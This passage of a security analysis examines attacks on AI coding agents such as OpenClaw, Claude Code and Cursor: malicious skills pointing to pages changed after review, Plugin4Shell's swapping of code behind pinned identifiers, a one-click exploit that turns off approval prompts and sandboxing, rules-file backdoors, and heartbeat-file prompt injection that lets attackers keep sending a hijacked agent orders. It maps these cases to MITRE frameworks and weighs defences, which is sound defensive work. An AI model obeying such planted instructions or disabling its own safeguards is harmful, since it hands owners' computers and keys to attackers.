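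Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read the skill file independently and found no malicious line. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing, spare the user the technical details and never display the access key. Hoppe notes that a competent author would write the same instructions for a young product that changes often. Only the linked address was wrong, and a reader would notice that only if they knew where Google actually hosts Stitch.

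A cautious model might refuse to follow a strange instruction on the linked page, but owners can't rely on that. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study by Yang and others that tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks worked about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. The instructions in that study were in the skill files, so the rates for a linked page could differ. But agents probably treat such a page similarly if the skill describes it as authoritative.

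AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR is the only source for both claims, and The Hacker News notes that the company was launching its own managed marketplace for skills and promoted it in the same report. AIR later described the skill as withdrawn, but Hoppe found the file still in the GitHub collection on September 23, three months after AIR published the test.

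The method in AIR's report is better supported than the numbers. Three weeks before the report, another security company, Trail of Bits, got malicious skills past several of the same scanners. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after a review. Real attackers had used the method for months, and the skills.sh campaign combined it with a changed package. The campaign's setup document fetched a program from a server, and the attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the skill.

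### Different code under the same identifier

One defence against malicious updates is version pinning, which keeps software on one exact version until somebody deliberately chooses another. Marketplaces for coding agents pin plugins, which are packages that can combine skills with tools. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that the marketplace reviews one snapshot of a plugin's code and records its 40-character identifier. From then on, the agent should install only that snapshot.

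Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, calculates the identifier from the contents of the snapshot, so changed code gets a different identifier. This makes the identifier a much stronger guarantee that the code is unchanged than a version number such as 1.0.16, which is only a label the publisher chooses.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, describes how pinning failed in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but didn't check which code it had received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how git looks up names to make the agent install other code while still reporting the approved version. Gemini CLI had a somewhat different flaw with the same result.

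The attack could also reach plugins installed long before. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approved a newer snapshot and moved its pin, the agent fetched the plugin again, and the attacker could swap the code at that point without any action by the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes two ways for an attacker to get control of a repository. The attacker can publish a useful plugin and turn it malicious later, or take over somebody else's repository. By AIR's own count, such takeovers had affected 925 skills on 134,000 agents.

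Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. On October 6, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) listed the same two versions. In September, Microsoft had no fix for Copilot, and Google said it would retire Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its platform already blocks the misleading names the attack depends on. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. GitHub's rule also does not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

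The patches from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's larger claims, such as "millions of agents affected", are harder to assess, and the company says in the same report that its own products protected its customers. AIR had working demonstrations against all four agents, but Help Net Security mentions no criminal attacks.

### What pinning, signing and re-scanning stop

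Defenders have three main ways to deal with a component that changes after approval. The table shows how each would have performed against the three kinds of change.

| What changes after review | Pinning | Signing | Re-scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The package (skills.sh, Postmark) | Stops it for anyone who pinned a clean version | Stops it only if someone other than the attacker has to sign | Can catch it once the new version is out |
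| A page the package links to (AIR's test) | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Can catch it only if the scanner also reads the page after the change |
| The code behind a pinned identifier (Plugin4Shell) | Fails unless the agent checks what it received | Stops it if a reviewer signs the files and the agent checks them | Misses it at the registry; might catch it on the user's machine |

Pinning would have protected developers from the Postmark update, since anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 would never have received 1.0.16. Similarly, a person who saved the skills.sh files on July 8 and refused updates would have kept harmless copies. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious, as it was for anyone who first installed the skills on July 12. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and move the pin occasionally. Plugin4Shell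 could reach installed plugins when the pin was moved. A small check fixes this problem. After downloading the code, the agent confirms that it has the approved snapshot and stops if it doesn't.

Signing lets software check that files match what the holder of a secret key approved. How much this helps depends on who holds the key. If publishers signed their own work, the Postmark copycat and the skills.sh attacker would have signed their malicious versions too. A publisher's signature helps more when an attacker takes over a repository, because the attacker may not get the key as well. It could also expose an impostor, provided that users knew to expect ActiveCampaign's signature on a Postmark tool. Protection is stronger if the reviewer signs the files after checking them and the agent verifies that signature on the files it is about to load. A malicious update would then fail the check,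 and so would code swapped behind a pin.

AIR's skill would still have passed a signature check because its files were the same before and after the attack. The signature would have covered the linked page's address but not its text.

ClawHub has re-scanned every active skill daily since February 2026, according to The Decoder. A daily scan on skills.sh might have shortened the 22-day malicious period to one or two days, if the scanner had recognised the setup document as harmful. Unlike a first scan, it could also have compared the new version with the old. A new line that copies every email to an outside address is easier to notice when the rest of the file hasn't changed.

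Scanners are unreliable, however. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings. A scanner could have caught AIR's skill only by following the link and reading the page after AIR had replaced it. In the case of Plugin4Shell, a scan at the registry would have examined the approved snapshot while users received something else. When a re-scan does find a problem, somebody still has to tell the people who already have the component, because hiding it from the registry doesn't notify them.

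The linked page therefore needs a different kind of protection. An author can copy the documentation into the package so that a pin or signature covers it too, but the copy goes out of date, which is the reason stated in AIR's skill for consulting the live page. An owner can instead limit which websites the agent may contact, or require approval before it installs software. This would probably have stopped the script, but it would also cause more interruptions. Hoppe concludes that writing one's own skills is safest. That is sound advice for programmers, but AIR aimed its advertisement mostly at people who don't program.

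Every installed copy depends on the same remote page, so defenders can stop the attack on all of them at once by blocking or seizing the page's address, whereas they would have to remove a malicious package from each machine separately.

### Can an unchanged skill be a rug pull?

All of these cases fall under OWASP's supply chain category, ASI04. ATLAS and ATT&CK separate them somewhat better.

| Case | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
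|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0104), AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0011.002) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |
| Postmark | T0104, T0109, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110) | T1195 |
| AIR's test | T0104, Reputation Inflation, LLM Prompt Injection (T0051); T0109 only on a broad reading | T1195, with the prompt injection entry added in version 20 |
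| Plugin4Shell | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010); T0109 if the attacker published the plugin | T1195, perhaps with Subvert Trust Controls (T1553) |

Postmark is the clearest match for the rug pull entry (T0109) because a developer published a working tool, people adopted it, and a malicious update followed. The skills.sh campaign also fits, but only for people who had installed the skills before July 11 and then received the change. Anyone who installed them later got skills that were already malicious. An investigator who recorded only T0109 for that campaign would describe the attacker's method correctly but misrepresent how most victims were exposed. Either incident would justify labelling the entry "realized".

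Plugin4Shell is harder to classify. If an attacker publishes a plugin and later swaps its code, the rug pull entry describes what happens to the user but leaves out the failed pin. A team that read the entry might conclude that pinning had solved the problem. ATT&CK's Subvert Trust Controls is closer to the flaw, because it covers attacks on the mechanisms that separate trusted code from untrusted code. If the attacker has taken over someone else's repository, T0109 hardly applies, because MITRE describes an attacker who originally published the component, so T0010 is the safer choice.

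AIR's skill is the hardest case to classify. Its timing exactly matches a rug pull, with a harmless component, a period of adoption and then an attack. But MITRE's definition requires a malicious update, and AIR never updated the skill. One could argue that the linked page was part of the component, since the skill didn't work without it, so changing the page was an update. This reading is reasonable, and it places the case under rug pulls, where an analyst would probably look first.

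T0109 is less helpful for preventing the attack. A defender who looks it up will want to pin the old version or inspect the changes in the new one. But the files in AIR's skill never changed, so even a perfect record of them would not have revealed the attack. The tool poisoning entry has the same problem, because it describes changes to the tool itself.

Prompt injection is the more accurate label for the second half of the attack, in which the agent read a page that an attacker controlled and followed its instructions. Used alone, though, that label makes the incident look like the office manager's courier website, where an agent happened to read a hostile page. Here the owner had installed a skill that sent the agent to the page and presented it as an authority. An analyst would do best to record T0104 for the skill and T0051 for the page, and to add a note that the page changed after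 the review. If the attacker keeps changing the page to issue new orders, T0108 (command and control) also applies.

OWASP's broader wording covers this case more easily because ASI04 emphasises components loaded at run time, which include the linked page. MITRE could cover it as easily by extending the rug pull entry to outside content that the agent fetches on a component's instructions.

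## Changed configuration: one click that removed an agent's safeguards

By default, OpenClaw asks its owner before it runs a dangerous command, and the owner can also confine commands to a sandbox. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how one visit to a malicious web page could turn off both protections and then run a command on the owner's computer. A researcher at depthfirst, which sells software that looks for flaws in code, built the attack as a demonstration. MITRE records it as ATLAS case study AML.CS0050.

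A script on the web page sent commands directly to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program. The attack needed no poisoned skill or false memory, and the language model played no part in it, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it.

### From a link to the owner's computer

OpenClaw's owner can manage the agent through a control page in a web browser. The page logs in to the Gateway with a token, a secret string that works like a password. The attack had four stages:

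1. The owner opens the attacker's web page, which opens the control page through a specially prepared link. The control page accepts a false Gateway address from the link, connects to it at once and sends the attacker the token.
2. The attacker's script uses the owner's browser to connect to the real Gateway.
3. The script logs in with the stolen token, turns off the approval prompt and moves the agent's commands out of the sandbox.
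4. The script runs a command directly on the owner's computer.

The attack worked even when the Gateway ran on the owner's computer, where most people run it and outsiders can't reach it, because the connection came from the owner's browser and the Gateway didn't check which website had started it. According to depthfirst, the whole sequence took milliseconds and the owner didn't have to type or approve anything. The demonstration's final command only created a harmless file.

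depthfirst didn't have to find a flaw in the sandbox. The Gateway's interface controlled the safeguards as well as the agent, and the stolen token gave full access to both. The advisory reproduced by GitLab adds that an attacker could also change the rules about which tools the agent may use.

Attackers could reach some owners more easily because their OpenClaw control interfaces were exposed on the public internet. Another researcher found hundreds of these interfaces in January 2026, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, and could read passwords and keys for connected services from the agent's configuration file.

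### What the patch left in place

The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.1.29 on January 30, two days before depthfirst published its account. The control page now requires confirmation before connecting to a new Gateway address. depthfirst advises owners to replace any token that may have leaked.

These steps stop the link from working again and lock out anyone who holds the old token, but they don't necessarily restore the settings. OpenClaw keeps its approval settings in a file, and depthfirst doesn't mention the patch resetting them. So someone who clicked a malicious link in January and updated in February could have a patched agent that still never asks for permission. An ordinary prompt injection in March could then do much more damage. The demonstration didn't test this, but it follows from the way OpenClaw stores its settings.

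MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10, but there is little sign that real attacks followed. The entry includes a February 3 assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which knew only of a proof of concept. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that CISA had not added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and gives an estimated likelihood of exploitation below 1%.

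That evidence dates from spring 2026 at the latest, and it probably wouldn't include small attacks. A home user is unlikely to notice a change that takes milliseconds, and even less likely to report it to CISA. Someone else had reported the flaw independently of depthfirst, so it can't have been very hard to find.

### Tool lists and instruction files

An agent's configuration includes its security settings, a list of the tools it can connect to, and often files of standing instructions. ATLAS covers changes to all of these in one entry, Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), but they need different checks.

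A tool list tells the agent's software which MCP servers to use and how to start them. Programming teams often keep this list in a shared code repository so that everyone on a project has the same tools. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) names MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136) as one of two flaws in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor asked a programmer to approve a tool once, then accepted later changes to its entry in the list without asking again. A malicious colleague, or someone who had taken over a colleague's account, could add a harmless tool, wait for others to approve it, and then change the command that started it. Cursor's developers fixed this in 2025 by making the editor ask for approval again after any change.

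MCPoison resembles a rug pull, but the attacker needs write access to the team's repository, not an account on a public registry. As with Plugin4Shell, the software accepted changed contents under a label that someone had already approved, so a team that checked only the names of its tools would have found nothing wrong.

Instruction files work differently because the model has to read and follow them. Programmers use "rules files" to tell coding assistants how to write code for a project, and often share them publicly. In March 2025, the company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. According to MITRE's record of the case, the researchers used invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file. The instructions led assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot to write code with security holes.

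Deleting the poisoned file would stop the assistant from adding more holes, but the existing ones would remain in the program. If the programmer had already released the program, the holes would be on its users' computers too. Those users might never have used an AI agent, so they would have little reason to check for this kind of attack.

Cursor responded that the risk was the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning to its website that appears when a file contains hidden characters. The warning helps only people who view the file there, and it doesn't flag harmful instructions written in visible text. For example, an instruction to use an outdated encryption method could look like an ordinary project rule.

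A repository can also contain hooks, which are commands that a coding agent's software runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. A hook is closer to an entry in a tool list than to a rules file, because the software runs it without input from the model. A cautious model may ignore a suspicious rule, but it cannot refuse a hook. Reviewers should therefore treat a hook as a program, even when it is only one line in a settings file.

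ATT&CK partly covers poisoned repository files. Version 18 added Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677), which Tenable describes as covering attackers who alter configuration files or build scripts in the automated systems that test and assemble software. This fits a coding agent that runs inside such a system, but fits less well when a programmer opens a poisoned project on a laptop, where there may be no automated build.

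### One technique under two tactics

In its February 2026 report on OpenClaw, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed modified configuration only under Defense Evasion, explaining that malicious content could disable the agent's security features. The ATLAS entry lists the technique under both Defense Evasion and Persistence. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) still gives both tactics and labels the technique "demonstrated". That label matches the three case studies attached to the entry in May 2026, all of which were exercises.

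MITRE also assigns a tactic to each step of a case study. The table compares three changes to OpenClaw's configuration in the July release. The last change comes from AML.CS0051, a separate demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer.

| Change | Technique | Tactic in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the approval prompt (AML.CS0050) | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Defense Evasion |
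| Moving commands out of the sandbox (AML.CS0050) | Escape to Host (T0105) | Privilege Escalation |
| Adding instructions to a file that loads into the system prompt (AML.CS0051) | T0081 | Persistence |

The first two changes happened moments apart, through the same interface and with the same token. Both altered saved settings, yet they have different technique numbers and tactics. None of the nine steps in AML.CS0050 is classified under Persistence.

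A defender who searched the case studies for Persistence would therefore not find the one-click attack, and after an incident might inspect the agent's memory, skills and instruction files without checking the approval setting. A defender who relied on the February report and looked only under Defense Evasion might turn the approval prompt back on but leave in place a line in an instruction file that tells the agent to fetch new orders. That defender would also miss context poisoning (T0080) and tool poisoning (T0110), which the July release lists only under Persistence.

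MITRE's choice is defensible if a tactic describes what the attacker wanted at that moment. The researcher turned off the prompt to run a command immediately and didn't need the change to last. But an investigator usually finds the altered setting first and has to guess its purpose. Any saved change can outlast the attack, whatever the attacker intended, so it would be safer to record Persistence as well. OpenClaw's threat model classes configuration tampering as a persistence threat.

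Searching by technique number avoids much of the problem, as long as the numbers are current. The July release lists AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109) only under Defense Evasion, although its definition seems closer to a way of gaining access. In the same release, publishing a poisoned skill is numbered T0115.002, and the older number, T0104, is no longer in the matrix. A team that saved its mappings in the spring would need to revise them.

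### A number that changed its meaning

Mapping the one-click attack to ATT&CK is even harder, because MITRE has since replaced ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic with Stealth and Defense Impairment. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that the split is based on the attacker's intent and that some techniques appear in both new tactics. Disabling an approval prompt belongs under Defense Impairment.

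But ATLAS leads to a different answer. In the July release, its Defense Evasion tactic still points to ATT&CK's TA0005, which is now the number for Stealth. Defense Impairment has a new number, TA0112. A program that follows MITRE's cross-reference would therefore record the one-click attack as hiding from working defences, even though the attacker had switched a defence off. A company that counts incidents by tactic could then conclude that nobody had tampered with its controls.

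The ATLAS entry for T0081 gives no ATT&CK equivalent, so there is no official technique-level link to correct this. Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) is probably the closest match for a disabled approval prompt. If the attacker only wants a new tool to start with each session, the change to the tool list may fit neither of the new tactics. An analyst has to choose the mapping case by case.

The wording of the ATLAS tactic is also a poor fit. It describes an attacker trying to avoid detection by "AI-enabled security software", such as a malware detector. OpenClaw's approval prompt gives a person the chance to say no, but it doesn't detect anything.

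### Checking for changes

MITRE has been slow to connect this technique to defences. In February, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed the technique's mitigations as "Still Under Investigation", and a copy of the ATLAS entry from May listed none. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, links attacks to defences through the files, programs and other objects that an attack affects. In August, MITRE had not yet defined any for T0081. Several general defences in ATLAS still apply, but no one has measured how well they protect an agent's configuration. The best evidence comes from how the safeguards failed in these cases.

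An integrity check compares the current configuration with a copy the owner has approved. It would have found the disabled prompt in OpenClaw, though only after the attacker's command had run. The approved copy must be stored where neither the agent nor its Gateway can change it, because an attacker who controls the computer could otherwise change both versions.

Such checks suit security settings best, since owners rarely change them and any difference is worth investigating. For tool lists, the comparison has to cover the full entry, including the command that starts the tool, or it would miss an attack like MCPoison. Instruction files are harder to check because some agents edit their own, and people soon ignore a check that raises an alarm every day. A comparison also won't reveal that a file was already poisoned when the programmer first downloaded it, as in the Rules File Backdoor.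 In that case, the programmer has to inspect the file with a tool that shows hidden characters.

### Who can write to the settings

Making settings read-only prevents a change instead of reporting it, but only if the restriction applies to whoever is making the change. Stopping the agent's file tools from editing the settings would be sensible against prompt injection, but it wouldn't have stopped the one-click attack, because the script used the owner's token and never went through the agent.

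A stronger design would prevent the Gateway from changing the most important settings. The owner could change them only from a separate account on the computer, so an attacker with a stolen token could misuse the agent but not remove its safeguards. The drawback is that an owner away from home couldn't change those settings from a phone. The protection would also fail if the attacker found another way to run commands with full control of the computer.

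OpenClaw's hand-written list of protected settings has already fallen behind the software once. It would be safer to list the few settings that can be changed remotely and lock everything else. If a developer then forgot to add a setting to the list, users would be unable to change it remotely, but the omission wouldn't create a security hole.

### When asking the owner works

MITRE recommends that a person approve an agent's actions, with more scrutiny for actions that could do more harm. Turning off the approval prompt should get some of the closest scrutiny. In OpenClaw, a request through the Gateway's interface was enough to turn it off. A prompt to confirm that change would have to appear where someone using the same access token couldn't dismiss it, such as in a separate app on the owner's phone.

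Even a prompt that works can fail to stop an attack. In the January demonstration of a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, Claude Code asked the user before running the harmful command. According to MITRE's case study, the user agreed because the researcher had registered a web address very similar to the registry's. The user could have refused but didn't have enough information to decide well. If the prompt had shown that the address had no connection to ClawdHub, the user might have answered differently.

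Requiring approval for configuration changes is more likely to work than requiring it for every command, mainly because configuration changes are less frequent. An owner who sees one request a month has time to read it. The request should describe the change in words the owner can understand, and the approval should cover only that exact change. NHIMG, a group concerned with the security of automated accounts, argues that agent instruction files should come under CM-3, a US government standard for controlling changes to configuration. For a software team, that could mean having a second person review any edit to a rules file, tool list or hook before colleagues receive it. This would make an attack like MCPoison harder if the reviewer understood what the new command did.

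### Isolation and logs

Correct settings don't guarantee that the protection works as the owner expects. In another ATLAS case study, AML.CS0067, researchers attacked a version of Claude Code that responds to activity on GitHub. The agent could run commands in an isolated environment without access to secret keys, but its built-in tool for reading files worked outside that environment, and the researchers used it to obtain a key. An integrity check would have missed the problem because the isolation settings were unchanged. Owners therefore need to test what each tool can reach as well as whether isolation is on.

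MITRE also advises building the sandbox from a clean copy before each run. This can remove an attacker's changes automatically, but only if the altered files are inside the sandbox. The Gateway controlled OpenClaw's safeguards from outside the sandbox, so a fresh sandbox would have started with the attacker's settings still in force. Regular reinstallation, which Microsoft recommends, would clear those settings as long as the owner starts again from a known good configuration.

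Logs help the owner identify a configuration known to be good. ATLAS recommends recording an agent's actions, its use of tools and any installation commands. For attacks like this one, the Gateway should also record every change to its settings, with the time and the connection that made it, and send the record to another machine. If the log shows that someone turned off the approval prompt on January 28, the owner can restore a backup from before that date and examine everything the agent did after the change. The owner should also check any other agents that share the configuration.

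## Scheduled tasks: an agent that keeps returning for orders

A scheduled instruction can run while the owner is asleep, whereas a poisoned memory usually does nothing until the owner raises a relevant subject. On February 3, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer published a demonstration in which OpenClaw read one web page and then kept returning to the researchers' server for new orders. MITRE records it as ATLAS case study AML.CS0051.

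### A file that the agent rereads every half hour

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that began when a user asked the agent to summarize a web page. Text on the page imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate the model's reasoning from everything else, which made the model more likely to follow that text. The agent downloaded a script from the researchers' site and ran it, and the script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md, a file in the agent's workspace.

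OpenClaw copies the text of this file into the system prompt at the start of every new chat session. By default, it also has the model carry out any tasks listed in the file every 30 minutes, a routine called the heartbeat. The added text told the agent to visit the researchers' server, look for new tasks and do them. The researchers didn't have to create a timer because OpenClaw already had one.

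According to a comment at the top of the file, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, leaving the file empty skips the heartbeat. The attacker's text would therefore have switched the feature on for an owner who had never used it. Such an owner can also check the file easily, since any task in it must have come from somebody else or from the agent.

Switching off the heartbeat but leaving the instructions in place would not have ended the attack, because they also took effect whenever the user greeted the agent, for example by typing "good morning". The researchers added this trigger to make the attack easier to demonstrate. It worked because the instructions were in the system prompt of each new session.

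The researchers then used the server to make the agent send them the unencrypted file where OpenClaw kept its access keys. The first script could have stolen the same file straight away, because it could already run any command on the computer. The heartbeat let the researchers think of new tasks later and assign them without tricking the agent again.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw asked for approval by default at the time. McCauley and colleagues report that it never asked before using a tool, while depthfirst, writing two days earlier about the one-click attack, said it asked before running dangerous commands. The two teams may have tested different set-ups. An approval prompt could have stopped the script, but the heartbeat was an ordinary feature working as intended.

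### Three kinds of scheduler

An agent's recurring tasks can be stored in the operating system's scheduler, in a cloud service or in the agent's own software, which can keep them as timed jobs or as text in a file that the agent rereads. An owner who checks only one of these places can easily miss a task in another.

| Scheduler | Where the task is recorded | Who can see it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
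| Operating system | The system's list of scheduled jobs | Anyone who administers the computer, and most security software | Deleting the job, or reinstalling the system |
| Agent: timed job | The agent's own database | The owner, in the agent's list of jobs | Deleting the job there, or reinstalling the agent without its old data |
| Agent: reread file | A text file in the workspace | Anyone who opens the file | Deleting the text, then starting a new session |
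| Cloud service | The provider's servers | The account holder and the provider | Deleting the automation in the account |

All major operating systems can start a program at a set time, and an agent that can run commands can usually create such a job. AATMF, another catalogue of attacks on AI, warns that attackers will use this to turn brief control of an agent into lasting control. Each step is a normal administrative task, so none looks suspicious alone. Once the job exists, the attacker may no longer need the agent, and removing it would leave the job running.

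When a timed job is stored in the agent's own database, the operating system's tools show only that the agent is running. The heartbeat file is harder still to find, because it doesn't have to appear in any list of jobs. But it is plain text, so an owner who knows to open it can read the attacker's instructions in full.

A cloud service can run an automation even when the owner's computer is off. Reinstalling everything on that computer would leave the automation untouched, and security software there would have no record of it. Changing the password may not be enough either, if the automation works through permissions that the owner granted earlier, such as access to a mailbox. The owner has to delete the automation and withdraw those permissions. A company also needs to know which employees have accounts with the service, which can be the hardest part if they signed up on their own.

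After an attack like HiddenLayer's, it is safer for the owner to stop the agent before looking for the planted text. An agent that is still running may fetch another task within half an hour, and that task could be to plant the text somewhere else. Once the agent is stopped, the owner should treat the whole computer as compromised, because the attacker's script ran before the heartbeat did and could have left anything behind. Blocking the attacker's server stops new orders from that address, but it does not stop anything that earlier orders have already set up.

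### Orders in plain language

*Agent Commander*, on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration from March 2026 that took the same idea further. It used a custom-built server where hijacked agents check in for work and receive all their orders in ordinary language. A conventional control server sends a compromised machine exact commands, but here the attacker could ask for a screenshot of the owner's inbox and leave the agent to work out how to get it.

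In the demonstration, Kimi Claw joined after analysing a document, NanoClaw after visiting a website, and OpenClaw after receiving an email, with no action by its owner. The researcher used OpenClaw's heartbeat. NanoClaw doesn't have one, so the attack made it create a scheduled task instead. Leaving out the heartbeat would therefore add little safety if the agent could still schedule its own tasks.

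The heartbeat also helps an attacker in other ways. OpenClaw has a standard reply for when nothing needs attention, which keeps the owner from getting a message every half hour, and the researcher found that it also hid the attacker's activity surprisingly well. Many owners also run the heartbeat on a cheaper model, which is usually easier to fool, even though nobody watches the routine. Embrace The Red advises owners who are worried about cost to run the heartbeat less often.

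But the agents did not reliably follow the planted instructions. Some carried out only part of them, one began to ignore them completely after a while, and another found the backdoor while summarizing its daily notes. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of the attacks than other models, although the researcher could get past it after some testing. An ordinary scheduled job runs the same program every time, but a hijacked agent may reject the planted instruction on any run, even though the instruction is still there. The blog gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how much this would hinder a real attacker, though someone controlling thousands of agents could probably tolerate many failures.

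A malicious skill could replace the web page or email. Terra Security points out that OpenClaw treats everything in the heartbeat file as trusted, so a skill that can write to the workspace can give itself a lasting control channel. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes using an indirect prompt injection to create a channel through which OpenClaw kept accepting the attacker's orders long after the original task ended.

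All of these are demonstrations by security researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell protection for agents. They are good evidence that the method works, since separate teams got lasting control of OpenClaw within about two months, but they don't show how often criminals use it. The case closest to real use so far is VirusTotal's discovery of malicious skills that wrote to agents' memory or configuration files.

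Operating-system schedulers have a very different record. MITRE's entry for the Windows version, *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), includes the 2022 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, in which the group Sandworm used scheduled tasks to start destructive software at a chosen time. It also lists several kinds of malware that use them to stay on a computer. A defender with limited time should still check the operating system's jobs first. The agent's schedule should come soon after, since far fewer tools check it.

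### Does ATT&CK's scheduled task entry apply?

MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), the parent entry (T1053), covers attackers who abuse "task scheduling functionality" to run malicious code once or repeatedly. Read broadly, that could include an agent's heartbeat, but the entry then describes operating system utilities that start programs or scripts. It lists no cloud services among its platforms, which are Windows, macOS, Linux, containers, network devices and ESXi (software for running virtual machines).

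This text dates from May 2026, before ATT&CK version 20 came out in October. The new version seems to have barely changed the idea of a scheduled job. In MITRE's list of changes, the Scheduled Job Creation data type got only a patch, the label for small corrections.

T1053 fits well when an agent creates a job in the operating system, because the result is the same job that a human intruder would have left. It fits the heartbeat file poorly. That file contains sentences that have an effect only if the model acts on them, and it neither contains a program nor starts one directly.

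An analyst might still choose T1053 for the heartbeat so that colleagues see straight away that the attack repeats. That is sensible as long as the analyst adds that the schedule belongs to the agent. Otherwise colleagues may search the operating system's list of jobs, find nothing and close the case.

### What the matching detection rules would miss

The difference matters most for detection, since many companies choose their alerts by ATT&CK number. MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of Scheduled Task/Job Abuse* (2025) sets out five rules for T1053. Roughly, they look for:

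- on Windows, a new or changed scheduled task, followed by an unusual program;
- on Linux, changes to the system's job files or timers by unexpected users or at odd intervals;
- on a Mac, new or altered files that start programs automatically;
- in containers, scheduled jobs or loops that keep running unfamiliar programs;
- on ESXi, changes to scheduled jobs and start-up scripts.

A rule that detects new scheduled jobs would have missed the attack in HiddenLayer's demonstration, because the attack created no job in the operating system. It changed a text file in the agent's workspace, which is not one of the places where the system keeps its schedule. The agent, already running with the owner's permission, then acted on the file. The attack did not have to set the half-hour interval either, because that was OpenClaw's default.

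The rules would do little better against NanoClaw's scheduled task if the agent stores it in its own database, as OpenClaw does. They could detect an ordinary system job planted by an agent, but the Linux rule's check for unexpected users would be less useful because an agent normally acts under its owner's account.

Containers are a partial exception, because the rule for them also covers file changes in storage that the container shares with the computer. If an agent runs in a container and its workspace is in that shared storage, the security software might record the change to the heartbeat file, but someone would still have to recognise a paragraph of English as an attack.

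Other rules may have caught the attack earlier, because many security products already treat downloading a script and immediately running it as suspicious. The later visits would have been harder to notice, because people install OpenClaw to fetch web pages and run commands.

A rule written for agents could raise an alert whenever anything changes the agent's heartbeat file or job database, and record which program made the change. The agent's software could also log what started each run, so that an investigator could tell runs the owner requested from runs a timer started. Embrace The Red recommends logging prompts because it is very hard to work out why an agent did something without them.

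Network records can also help reveal a hijacked agent. A computer that contacts the same unfamiliar address every 30 minutes, day and night, is worth investigating, whatever the cause. This check would have worked against HiddenLayer's demonstration at its default setting. It would work less well against agents that check in only occasionally, as Embrace The Red expects hijacked agents will eventually do.

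### Putting the attack together in ATLAS

ATLAS covers the remote control under AI Agent (T0108). In February, MITRE's title for the HiddenLayer case included "Command & Control," but its table of OpenClaw techniques had no row for that tactic. By April 17, *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, Oeltjenbruns's step-by-step diagram of the case, recorded the agent's visits to the server as T0108.

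T0108 covers where the agent's orders come from, but not what makes the agent return for more. MITRE's definition leaves that to two other entries, modified configuration (T0081) and context poisoning (T0080), and doesn't mention a timer. ATLAS seems to have had no separate entry for an agent's own scheduler as of its July 2026 release, in which MITRE still classified the change to the heartbeat file as T0081. A scheduling entry would have been the obvious place for that change. MITRE may have added one in a later monthly release.

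Two older entries, which MITRE added in September 2025, come close to covering this attack. Activation Triggers is a Discovery technique for finding out what activates an agent, so it covers learning about the heartbeat but not changing it. LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered covers instructions that take effect after a later event. A timer going off every half hour is such an event, and this entry is probably the best available way to record that the attack repeats.

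In PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's case study, two of the 18 steps are listed under Persistence, and neither mentions the half-hour timer. The first records the changed file as T0081. The second records the poisoning of every new conversation as T0080.001, the Thread sub-technique of context poisoning, and describes the behaviour as starting when the victim greets the agent. A reader who saw only the case study could conclude that a hijacked agent is harmless as long as nobody talks to it, but in HiddenLayer's account the agent also acted every 30 minutes unprompted.

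The Thread label could also mislead an owner during clean-up by suggesting that deleting the conversation would end the attack. In this case the instructions were in a file that was loaded into every new conversation, so an owner could delete every conversation without removing the cause. T0081 correctly directs the owner to that file.

The table combines existing entries for each place where an attacker might put a recurring task. If the attack began with a web page or an email, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) comes before all of them.

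| What the attacker plants | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
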